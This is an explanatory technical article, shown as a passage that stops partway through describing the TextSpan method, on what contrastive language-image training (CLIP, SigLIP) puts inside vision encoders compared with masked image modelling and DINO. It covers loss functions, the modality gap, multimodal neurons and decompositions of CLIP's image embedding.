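# What contrastive language-image training puts inside a vision model: CLIP and SigLIP compared with masked image modelling

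## What are CLIP, SigLIP and masked image modelling, and what does it mean to look inside them?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method that OpenAI released in early 2021. It trains two neural networks together, one for pictures and one for text, to place each picture and its caption near each other in a shared space. SigLIP, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a variant that scores the pairs differently. Masked image modelling hides part of a picture and trains a network to fill in the gap, so it needs no captions. Each method produces an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers). Other systems use those vectors to sort photographs, search them or answer questions about them.

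The methods often train almost the same network. A CLIP encoder and a masked image modelling encoder can have the same number of layers, the same width and the same arrangement of parts, and differ only in the numbers set by training. If one contains a component that responds to dogs and the other doesn't, the architecture is unlikely to explain the difference. The training task (the objective) might explain it, and so might the images each network was trained on, but the effects of the two are hard to separate.

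### One picture through a vision transformer

The shared network is usually a vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from text transformers. Our example is the paper's Base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, processing a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side.

The model cuts the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid, which gives 196 square patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned matrix maps them to a vector, also of length 768 in this model (the Large model uses 1,024). This vector is the patch token. The model adds a learned position vector to every patch token, because otherwise nothing would mark where in the picture the patch came from. It also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. So 197 tokens enter the first of twelve layers, and every layer performs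 two steps:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Here z stands for the whole stack of tokens, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size.

Attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information. An attention head computes three short vectors from each token, called the query, key and value. For each token, it compares the query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. A head might carry information from the patches that show a face into the class token. ViT-B/16 has twelve heads per layer, or 144 in all. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token alone. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a function that passes large positive values almost unchanged and flattens most negative ones to nearly zero, and maps the result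 back to 768. The 3,072 values in the middle are the neurons, and there are 36,864 of them across the twelve layers.

The "z +" in both lines matters a good deal for anyone who wants to look inside. No layer overwrites a token; each one adds something to it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and at the end of the last layer the class token is a plain sum:

final class token = starting vector + 12 attention outputs + 12 MLP outputs

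Each attention output is itself a sum of one term per head, plus a constant. A researcher can therefore measure how much, say, head 5 of layer 11 contributed directly to the final vector. This measurement leaves out indirect effects, such as how a head in layer 3 changes what layers 4 to 12 compute. A last layer normalisation also rescales the whole sum, so the terms are not quite independent.

### From many tokens to one vector

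To compare an image with a caption, the encoder has to reduce its tokens to a single vector, the embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use the final class token as this vector. CLIP's vision transformer also takes the final class token, but then applies a learned matrix that maps it into a space shared by images and text (512 dimensions for the Base models).

CLIP also came in a version built on ResNets, an older kind of network that slides small filters over the picture. This version has no class token. It ends with attention pooling, a single attention layer that selects what to keep from each position in the picture, using a query computed from the average over all positions. SigLIP uses attention pooling on top of a vision transformer, with a learned query that is the same for every picture. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), whose models keep SigLIP's architecture,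 gives a sequence length of 256 for a 16 × 16 grid of patches, which leaves no room for a class token.

CLIP's vision transformer builds up its summary of the image through the layers, and we can observe the summary at each one. SigLIP instead gathers the summary in one step after the last layer, so a method that decomposes CLIP's class token into contributions from attention heads needs reworking before it applies to SigLIP.

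### The families of encoders

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million picture–text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and names from English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to write captions word by word, but it learned slowly. A model that predicted which words occur in a caption, regardless of order, learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) three times faster. Training the model to match pictures with their captions within a batch, instead of predicting words, was another four times faster. CLIP can classify pictures without labelled examples by embedding a phrase such as "a photo of a beagle" for each class and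 choosing the phrase nearest to the picture. On ImageNet, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

CLIP scores each caption against the others in its batch. SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), instead classifies each picture–caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. They trained it on WebLI, a Google collection of web images with their text. SigLIP 2, released in February 2025, comes in sizes from 86 million to 1 billion parameters. It adds captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction, so its training is no longer purely language-image contrastive.

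Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed masked image modelling, under that name, in *BEiT*. The method uses no captions and is modelled on the fill-in-the-blank training of the language model BERT. They expected that predicting raw pixels would waste the network's capacity on fine detail and on relations between nearby pixels, so BEiT predicts discrete codes instead. It hides about 40% of an image's patches and predicts which of 8,192 codes a separately trained network assigns to each hidden patch.

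Within months, two groups had returned to predicting pixels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid 75% of the patches, because with fewer hidden, a network can fill the gaps by extending nearby lines and textures. Their model, MAE, runs the encoder on only the visible patches. A small second network, the decoder, rebuilds the missing pixels and is discarded after training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a simpler design in *SimMIM*, where the encoder also processes placeholder tokens for the hidden patches and a single linear layer predicts the colours. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that both models beat BEiT on classification, segmentation and object detection. So the worry about pixels did not hold up for accuracy after further training, but it may still be right about what the features represent.

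All three compute the loss only on hidden patches. Their training doesn't require a vector that summarizes the image, and Bao and colleagues averaged the patch tokens to get one for classification.

The image-only models most often compared with CLIP are a fourth group, the DINO family. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. The teacher gets only large crops, while the student also gets small ones, so the student has to infer the scene from a fragment. DINO's loss acts on the class token, as CLIP's does, but DINO uses no text. Its loss also doesn't push different pictures apart, unlike the losses of image-only contrastive methods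 such as MoCo and SimCLR.

Its successors scaled up the method. *DINOv2* (2023) used a large curated set of images, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters and compressed it into smaller ones. Both also include a masked-prediction term in the training objective. CLIP and DINOv3 therefore differ in more than whether they train on captions.

| Model | Training task | Training pictures | Whole-picture vector |
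|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | Match captions within a batch | 400 million, with text | Class token; attention pooling in the ResNets |
| SigLIP (2023) | Judge each picture–caption pair | WebLI, with text | Attention pooling |
| BEiT (2021) | Predict codes of hidden patches | ImageNet, about 1.2 million | None in training |
| MAE, SimMIM (2021) | Predict pixels of hidden patches | ImageNet | None in training |
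| DINO (2021) | Match a teacher across crops | ImageNet, labels unused | Class token |
| DINOv3 (2025) | The same, plus masked prediction | 1.689 billion | Class token |

The differences in the third column are a problem for most ready-made comparisons. The original CLIP differs from the original MAE in its objective, but it was also trained on about three hundred times as much data and on a different kind of picture.

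Researchers still use DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 as reference points in 2026. *CODI* (2026), from October, compares a new training method with released versions of both. *UltraBench 2* (2026) tests four DINOv3 models on ultrasound images, and *HERO* (2026) applies the DINO recipe to microscope slides of tumours. These research uses don't establish which encoder any commercial assistant uses, but the general design is well known. Systems that answer questions about an uploaded photograph are called vision-language models. In these, an image encoder produces vectors, and a language model takes them in alongside the words of the question. Tschannen and colleagues list supplying these vectors among the core purposes of SigLIP 2, and Siméoni and colleagues count robotics and video understanding among the uses of patch-level features. What the vectors contain matters in practice because if the encoder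 has merged two things into one vector, the language model is unlikely to be able to separate them.

### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on an encoder's frozen activations. If it can tell indoor from outdoor scenes, the activations carry that information in an easily readable form. A poor score is harder to interpret. A Large MAE model scored 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning, which continues training all of the encoder's weights on the labels. Shrinking the decoder from eight blocks to one lowered the probe score to 65.5%, but the fine-tuned score barely changed, at 84.8%. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that the last layers of such a network specialise in reconstruction, so with a shallow decoder the encoder has to do more of the reconstruction itself. The probe score therefore depends on how a layer arranges its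 information as well as how much it has. Xie and colleagues reported probe scores for SimMIM but chose not to judge their method by them.

ICLR Blogposts' *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of these methods, points out that a network may encode a property and never use it, so a good score does not prove that the network uses the property. To test that, researchers have to intervene in the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the output gets. Setting the contribution to zero is crude because it can put the network in a state that never arose in training, which may cause some of the damage. Replacing the contribution with its average over many pictures removes only what varies from one picture to the next. A related technique, activation patching, replaces the activation with one from a different picture, such as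 a picture of a dog instead of a cat. A small loss after ablation does not prove that the component was unused, because another component may carry the same information.

Single neurons are often polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that takes one activation vector x, encodes it as a much longer vector h that is almost entirely zeros, and decodes h back into an approximation x̂. In the TopK version:

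h = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dh + b

E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Instead of fixing k, an older version penalises the sum of the absolute values in h, which also drives most of them to zero. If x has 768 entries, h has 6,144 and k is 32, the autoencoder approximates each activation as a weighted sum of 32 directions from a dictionary of 6,144. Each direction is only a candidate feature, because training rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction, and researchers have to check afterwards whether the directions mean anything to a person.

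Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of representations. Run 1,000 pictures through two encoders. For each encoder, subtract the average vector and fill a 1,000 × 1,000 table with the dot product of every picture's vector with every other's. Call the tables K and L. Then

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

which is the cosine similarity of the two tables, read as long vectors. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it works for encoders of different widths because the tables have the same size. Rotating all the vectors of one encoder leaves it unchanged. But a rotation mixes every neuron with every other and can turn neat single-topic neurons into a jumble. Two encoders can score a perfect 1 and look nothing alike to someone inspecting neurons.

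### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers call a feature interpretable by three different standards. The loosest is that people can tell what the feature responds to. Researchers test this by showing people the images that activate it most and checking whether they can pick out new images that will also activate it. A stricter standard is that a short text correctly describes what activates the feature, weakly as well as strongly. Some features meet the first standard but not this one, because a particular grain of texture, or an edge at a certain angle near the bottom of the frame, can be easy to see but hard to describe briefly. The third standard is causal and requires that changing the feature changes the output in the way its description predicts. For example, removing a "dog" feature should make the encoder worse at recognizing dogs but not trucks. A neuron whose top-activating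 images all clearly show dogs can fail this test if later layers don't use it.

Both of the stricter tests are easier to run on CLIP than on MAE or DINO. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so one can remove the "dog" feature and check directly whether the image's embedding moves away from that of "a photo of a dog". MAE outputs pixels through a decoder that researchers usually discard after pretraining, and DINO outputs a vector in a space that contains no text. For both models, researchers usually have to train a classifier on top of the encoder and measure how its predictions change, so the result also depends on the classifier.

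Text descriptions have a similar built-in bias. TextSpan, described in ICLR Blogposts, takes the outputs of CLIP's attention heads and selects, from a fixed list of phrases, those that account for most of the variation. This works because CLIP already places images and text in the same space. To extend the method to other vision transformers, Balasubramanian and colleagues first had to map those models' components into CLIP's space. An encoder trained without captions may therefore score worse on such a test because its features are harder to describe, because the mapping lost information, or because the list lacks the right phrase.

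## What do the softmax and sigmoid losses reward?

CLIP and SigLIP both compute their losses from a table of similarities between pictures and captions. For a batch of N pictures and their N captions, the image encoder turns picture i into an embedding xᵢ, the text encoder turns caption j into an embedding yⱼ, and the model rescales both to length 1. The dot product xᵢ·yⱼ is then their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. These similarities form an N × N table with a row for each picture, a column for each caption, and the matched pairs on the diagonal.

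CLIP's loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction uses one row of the table and is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for picture i, out of all N captions. The second uses one column and is the probability of the right picture for caption i. The factor 1/2N averages over these 2N choices. Softmax is the name for this way of turning scores into probabilities that sum to one, and many papers call the whole loss InfoNCE. The learned positive scale t sets how sharply the probabilities respond to a difference in cosine. Papers on CLIP usually quote its inverse, the temperature τ = 1/t. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01 in training, so t ends at 100.

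SigLIP's loss treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( 1 + exp(−zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b)) )

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 for a matched pair and −1 for a mismatched one, and b is a learned offset called the bias. The model classifies a pair as a match if its score, t xᵢ·yⱼ + b, is above zero, that is, if the cosine exceeds the threshold −b/t. The equation in Zhai and colleagues' paper gives b the opposite sign. The version above uses the sign in their code, which is the one that makes sense with their starting values of t = 10 and b = −10.

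### A batch of two pairs

Suppose a batch holds two pairs, both matched cosines are 0.30, both mismatched cosines are 0.10, and t = 10. Under the softmax loss, every row and column contains the scores 3 and 1, and each contributes log(1 + e⁻²), about 0.127. If every cosine rises by 0.2, the scores become 5 and 3, but the difference is still 2, so the loss is still 0.127.

Under the sigmoid loss with b = −10, a matched pair starts with a score of 3 − 10 = −7 and contributes log(1 + e⁷), about 7.00. After the rise, its score is −5 and it contributes 5.01. Each mismatched pair contributes only 0.0001 before the rise and 0.0009 after it. Unlike the softmax loss, which depends only on differences within a row or column, the sigmoid loss therefore depends on where each cosine lies relative to a threshold.

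The sigmoid loss penalises high cosines between pictures and mismatched captions. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, roughly the size that Zhai and colleagues recommend, each picture has 32,767 mismatched captions. If all of them started at a cosine of 0.10, the rise would increase the sum of their small loss terms from about 4.0 to 29.9, and the total loss per picture from 11.0 to 34.9.

This imbalance is why b starts at −10. A pair with a cosine of zero then gets a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is close to the true share of matches in a large batch. With b = 0, such pairs would start with a match probability of one half, and the first large updates would go into correcting that. In a test with a Base-sized model, Zhai and colleagues measured 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet without labelled examples when b started at −10, 61.7% when it started at 0 and 62.0% with no bias term. The effect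 was small unless t also started low. With t = 1 and b = 0, accuracy fell to 53.7%.

The starting values put the threshold at a cosine of 1, so the model at first classifies every pair as a mismatch. Training lowers the threshold. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) reports t ≈ 117.8 and b ≈ −12.9 for one trained SigLIP 2 model, which puts its threshold at about 0.11.

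Both losses also give more weight to pairs that are easy to confuse. In the softmax loss, the push on a wrong caption is proportional to the probability the model gives it. For a photograph of a beagle, a wrong caption about a corgi might have a cosine of 0.25 and one about a truck a cosine of 0.05. The push on the corgi caption is then about 7 times as strong as on the truck caption at t = 10, and nearly 500 million times as strong at t = 100. Zhai and colleagues tested the sigmoid loss by ignoring some of the mismatched pairs during training. Keeping only the hardest mismatched pairs almost preserved the model's quality, while keeping only the easiest did not work at all.

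Roughly, the losses reward an image encoder for representing any property of a picture that helps to tell its caption from similar captions in the batch. They don't reward a property that captions never mention, unless it correlates with one they do mention. The losses also don't constrain how the embedding arranges this information, because rotating all the image and text embeddings together leaves every dot product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If individual coordinates of a CLIP embedding turn out to have a meaning, it must come from something other than the loss formula, such as the architecture or the optimiser.

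### Alignment and uniformity

In 2020, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed two measures, alignment and uniformity, that are now commonly used to describe contrastive losses. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) defines alignment as the average distance between the two embeddings of a matched pair. It defines uniformity as the average, over pairs of embeddings, of a Gaussian function of their distance, e to the power −c‖x − x′‖², where c is a positive constant. This average is small when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. Lower is better for both measures.

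The names correspond to two parts of the softmax loss. For one picture, the row term is

−t xᵢ·yᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ)

The first part falls as the picture's embedding moves closer to its caption's, and the second falls as the picture's embedding moves away from those of captions in general. Wang and Isola studied the case where one encoder produces both embeddings, as in image-only contrastive training. They showed that as the number of mismatched examples grows without limit, the loss favours both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity. With a shared encoder, pushing mismatched embeddings apart spreads out the whole set.

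CLIP has two encoders, and its table contains no cosines between two pictures or two captions. The loss therefore doesn't directly penalise pictures for being close together, as long as each is closer to its own caption than to the others. Mager and colleagues argue that this is why the result for a single encoder doesn't apply to CLIP.

### What would perfect embeddings look like?

Much of the theory leaves out the encoders. It treats each embedding as a vector that can go anywhere on the sphere and derives which arrangement gives the lowest loss. A real encoder has less freedom, because it computes every embedding with the same weights, and similar pictures tend to get similar embeddings whether or not that lowers the loss.

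Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, solved this problem for the sigmoid loss when the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are pairs. Their answer uses a simplex, a set of N unit vectors that are all equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(N−1) between any two. Three such vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For the softmax loss, earlier work had shown that the best free embeddings form a simplex, with each picture exactly on top of its caption, and Lee and colleagues showed that this holds at any temperature. For the sigmoid loss, they proved that the best arrangement always has the form

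xᵢ = (wᵢ, δ) / √(1 + δ²)

yᵢ = (wᵢ, −δ) / √(1 + δ²)

where the vectors wᵢ form a simplex and δ, which is zero or more, adds one coordinate that separates pictures from captions. At δ = 0, matched pairs coincide. As δ grows, the pictures move towards one pole and the captions towards the other. In the limit every picture is exactly opposite every caption, an arrangement called antipodal, and the embeddings no longer carry any information about which caption belongs to which picture.

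Which of these arrangements is best depends on t. Lee and colleagues fixed b at −t, as in SigLIP's starting values, and took N ≥ 4. The simplex is then best if t > ((N−1)/N) log(N−3), and the antipodal arrangement is best if t < ½ log((N−2)/2). For 512 pairs in 512 dimensions these limits are about 6.2 and 2.8, so SigLIP's starting value of 10 is well within the range where the simplex is best. The antipodal arrangement is best at small t because each picture has one match and N − 1 mismatches. If the score responds only weakly to the cosine, the model can't reduce the loss on the match much without adding more loss on the mismatches. Lee and colleagues saw the predicted pattern when they optimised free vectors, and a similar one when they trained a two-layer network on random inputs. They did not test a trained SigLIP model.

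Their assumptions fit a trained SigLIP poorly. The model embeds billions of pairs in about a thousand dimensions, so the number of pairs, N, is far larger than the number of dimensions, d. Setting b to −t also fixes the threshold at a cosine of 1, whereas training lowers it to about 0.11.

Bangachev and colleagues, who also work with free embeddings, dropped both assumptions and let t and b vary. They proved that the sigmoid loss can approach zero exactly when one threshold separates the whole table, so that no mismatched cosine is higher than any matched cosine. The threshold r is the midpoint between the lowest matched and highest mismatched cosine, and the margin m is half the distance between them. If m is zero, the loss need not vanish. In the two-pair example, r is 0.20 and m is 0.10. Setting b = −rt gives every pair a score at least tm from zero on the correct side, so the loss shrinks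 roughly like e to the power −tm as t grows. Each matched pair contributes 0.31 at t = 10 and b = −2, and 0.00005 at t = 100 and b = −20. If all cosines rise by 0.2, a new value of b fully compensates, so the threshold is absolute at any one moment of training but the model can move it.

To approach zero, the sigmoid loss needs a single cosine threshold that separates matches from mismatches for all pictures, while the softmax loss allows each row its own. Suppose a batch has three pairs. One has a vague caption and a matched cosine of 0.30. The other two are beagle photographs with matched cosines of 0.60, and one of them has a cosine of 0.40 with the other's caption. If the remaining cosines are below 0.30, each match has the highest cosine in its row and column, so the softmax loss can go to zero as t grows. The sigmoid loss can't, because no threshold is below the 0.30 match and above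 the 0.40 mismatch. SigLIP's loss therefore rewards making cosines comparable across pictures much more than CLIP's does.

This also affects how to interpret overlap between matched and mismatched pairs. Mantini and Shah (2026), in *BiCLIP*, pooled the angles between CLIP's embeddings over a dataset of textures and found that the distributions for matched and mismatched pairs overlap by 0.539, where 1 means identical. They take this to show that a plain dot product is inadequate for classification. But CLIP classifies a picture by comparing captions for that picture only, so the pooled overlap can be large without causing any errors. It would be a more direct problem for a model that uses the same threshold for every picture.

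Bangachev and colleagues compared their theory with eight released SigLIP models on ImageNet's validation pictures. No single threshold separates all matched pairs from all mismatched ones, but one does after they discard the lowest 5% of matched cosines and the highest 5% of mismatched ones. In the smallest model, the lowest remaining matched cosine is 0.038 and the highest remaining mismatched one is 0.018. Discarding 5% of mismatches is generous, since it removes about 50 wrong captions for a picture compared with 1,000. Matched pairs are also far from the perfect alignment of the simplex, with an average cosine between 0.095 and 0.138, or an angle of more than 80 degrees.

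### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's picture and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the sphere. They called this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average picture embedding and the average text embedding. CLIP's gap was 0.82 on 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, where the largest possible value is 2. They found the same separation in contrastive models for video, medical images and protein sequences.

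Liang and colleagues traced part of the gap between image and text embeddings to initialisation. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone whose direction depends on those weights, so the two encoders start with their embeddings in different places. To test whether this fully explained the gap, they trained small CLIP models on COCO from two starting points. With ordinary random weights, the gap was 1.19 before training and 1.30 after. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Initialisation therefore affects the size of the gap, but training produces one even when the embeddings start nearly aligned.

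Another proposed cause of the gap is that captions leave out most of what images show. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes this explanation to Schrodi and colleagues, who blame an information bias in the training data. An experiment by Mager and colleagues shows that a gap can arise without this imbalance. They used the softmax loss to train two small vision transformers on altered views of the same handwritten digits, with no text. The two encoders had identical starting weights, and their embeddings coincided at the start. At a temperature of 0.01, the embeddings separated to a distance of 0.75, and a linear probe could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07, and the probe soon did no better than chance. Uninformative captions may still widen the gap in CLIP,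 which this experiment didn't test.

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, had already reached a similar conclusion by simulating an ideal case without the other suspected causes. They proposed the name "contrastive gap" because the gap comes from contrastive training and doesn't require two modalities. The results at high temperature suggest a narrower claim, that the softmax loss produces the gap when the temperature is low.

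Mager and colleagues attribute the effect of temperature to the pairs that a model gets wrong. At a low temperature, when a picture's best wrong caption beats the right one, the loss is roughly the difference between the two cosines divided by the temperature τ. For example, one picture's right caption might lose by 0.05 and another's might win by 0.20, with one rival caption each. If both differences are halved at τ = 0.01, the loss on the first picture drops from 5.01 to 2.58, and the loss on the second stays below 0.0001. At τ = 0.1, the first drops only from 0.97 to 0.83, and the second rises from 0.13 to 0.31. So at a low temperature, a model that makes some mistakes can reduce its loss by moving all its cosines closer together, which packs the embeddings into narrow cones.

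Liang and colleagues' results fit this account. They moved CLIP's picture and text embeddings towards each other, rescaled them to length 1 and computed the loss again. At CLIP's own temperature, closing the gap raised the loss. At higher temperatures, closing it lowered the loss. In a simulation with six pairs, closing the gap no longer raised the loss once they removed the two wrongly ranked pairs. The rescaling may account for part of the effect in CLIP. Removing what all the pictures have in common shortens each vector, and restoring its length enlarges the remaining differences, including those on wrongly ranked pairs.

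The squeezing argument explains why each set of embeddings becomes narrow, but not why the two sets end up apart. Adding the same amount to every cosine doesn't change the softmax loss, so two narrow cones in the same place can have the same loss as two cones far apart. The digit encoders started in the same place and still separated, so something during training must push them apart, but the analysis of the loss alone doesn't identify what.

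For the sigmoid loss, Bangachev and colleagues derived a gap directly. If every matched pair has a positive cosine, every mismatched pair has a negative one, and there are at least d + 2 pairs in d dimensions, then some direction h has a positive dot product with every picture and a negative one with all but at most d of the captions. One can build h by adding up at most d picture embeddings with positive weights. A caption that matches none of those pictures has a negative cosine with each of them, and so with their sum. With ten billion pairs and a thousand dimensions, the exceptions make up at most one caption in ten million.

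All eight SigLIP models have such a gap, and a flat boundary separates their picture and text embeddings without error. But none meets the theorem's condition, because at least 5% of the mismatched cosines in each model are above zero. The proof as it stands therefore doesn't explain the separation. It shows that a gap is unavoidable in an idealised case that the models approach only on average, with mean mismatched cosines between −0.038 and −0.002.

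The gap matters for interpretability because the changes that remove it also change what a linear probe can read. Mager and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, once with its learned temperature near 0.01 and once while raising the temperature to 0.70. The higher temperature shrank the gap from 0.88 to 0.02. Accuracy on ImageNet without labelled examples fell from 51.9% to 15.5%, and the share of COCO pictures for which the right caption ranked first fell from 75.8% to 49.7%. Yet the average precision of linear probes for the objects in a picture rose from 18% to 70%. Some of that improvement may be because probes are hard to train on embeddings packed into a narrow cone, since these probes were trained alongside the encoder at a fixed learning rate.

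CLIP can lose most of its gap without this drop in accuracy. Mager and colleagues also kept the temperature low and replaced about 1% of the mismatched picture–caption comparisons with comparisons inside one modality, so that separating the modalities no longer lowered the loss. The gap fell to 0.12 and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, to 54.0%. In this setting the low temperature helped accuracy, and most of the gap was a side effect that they could remove. However, object probes on the picture embeddings stayed at about 18%, so closing the gap did not by itself make objects easier to read.

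## What do neurons and attention heads in CLIP respond to?

Individual neurons inside CLIP are more likely to be meaningful than individual coordinates of its embeddings, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, while the loss gives individual coordinates no meaning of their own.

### Neurons for a person or an idea

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied RN50x4, a CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. They examined its neurons using feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image step by step to make one neuron as active as possible. They also looked at dataset examples, the existing pictures that activate the neuron most.

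Neuron 244, in the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder, responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to pictures of the word "spider". The encoder receives the word as pixels, so it must have learned to recognise written words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares this neuron with one in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but hardly to drawings of them. The comparison can't show that captions caused the difference, because the two networks also differ in architecture and training pictures. The idea of a multimodal neuron comes from neuroscience. Quiroga and colleagues found neurons in the human brain that behave this way, and the most famous one responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

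OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same work, lists many more neurons. Some appear to count, and others respond to styles of art. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Some of the groupings are offensive. Neuron 1257, for example, responds both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas.

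OpenAI called the majority of the model's neurons readily interpretable, but it based this judgement mostly on looking at the images that activate each neuron most. Nick Cammarata, one of the team, labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to see what a few neurons respond to at every level of activation. He found that neurons sometimes respond to different things at medium and strong activation, so the top images can be a poor guide to the rest. Examining neurons one at a time also misses information spread across several of them. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron and no neat combination of units such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along a direction involving many neurons.

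### The embedding as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, started from the output instead. They worked with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, in its vision transformer versions. Since the final class token is a sum over layers, multiplying it by CLIP's output matrix P makes the embedding a sum too:

embedding = P z₀ + Σₗ P Aₗ + Σₗ P Mₗ

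Here z₀ is the starting class token, and Aₗ and Mₗ are what the attention and the MLP of layer l add to it. The attention term splits further, into one piece for each head h and each token i:

P Aₗ = Σₕ Σᵢ cᵢₗₕ, where cᵢₗₕ = αᵢₗₕ P Wₗₕ zᵢ

The attention weight αᵢₗₕ is how much the class token draws from token i in that head. The matrix Wₗₕ combines the head's value and output matrices, and zᵢ is the token as it enters the layer. Gandelsman and colleagues handled the last layer normalisation by recording its scale for each picture and including it in P.

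Summing the pieces over tokens gives a head's contribution, and summing over heads gives a patch's contribution. All of these vectors lie in the embedding space that images share with text, so the dot product of a head's contribution with the text embedding of "a triangle" measures how much that head adds to the image's match with the phrase.

As a toy example, take an embedding with only two dimensions, where the phrase "red" points along the first and "triangle" along the second. Three heads write the following contributions for four pictures:

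| | Red triangle | Red circle | Blue triangle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Head B | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Head C | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Embedding | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.1) |

The red triangle scores 0.8 on "red", and head A supplies 0.6 of that. To mean-ablate head A, we replace its output with its average over the four pictures, (0.3, 0.1). Every picture then scores 0.5 on "red", so the model can no longer distinguish red from blue. It can still distinguish triangles from circles, which now score 0.7 and 0.2, because head B carries most of the shape information. Mean-ablating head C changes nothing because its output is the same for all four pictures.

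Gandelsman and colleagues did the same to whole groups of terms and measured zero-shot ImageNet accuracy. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Doing this to all the attention layers before the last four also made little difference, but including those four reduced accuracy drastically. The late attention layers therefore directly contribute most of what the classifier uses. The MLPs and early layers still matter indirectly, because they compute the tokens that the late heads take as input.

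The sum over patches gives a heatmap showing where in the picture a match comes from. Gandelsman and colleagues turned these heatmaps into object outlines for 4,276 ImageNet pictures with marked objects, and classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background. GradCAM, the best earlier method on this measure, reached 70.3%.

### Putting phrases to heads

To find out what a head writes, Gandelsman and colleagues developed TextSpan. It needs the head's contributions for many pictures and a list of candidate phrases, and it repeats two steps:

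1. Take the dot product of every phrase with every head output, and choose the phrase whose dot products vary most from picture to picture.
2. Remove the direction of that phrase from the head outputs and from the remaining phrases, so that the next choice has to account for something new.

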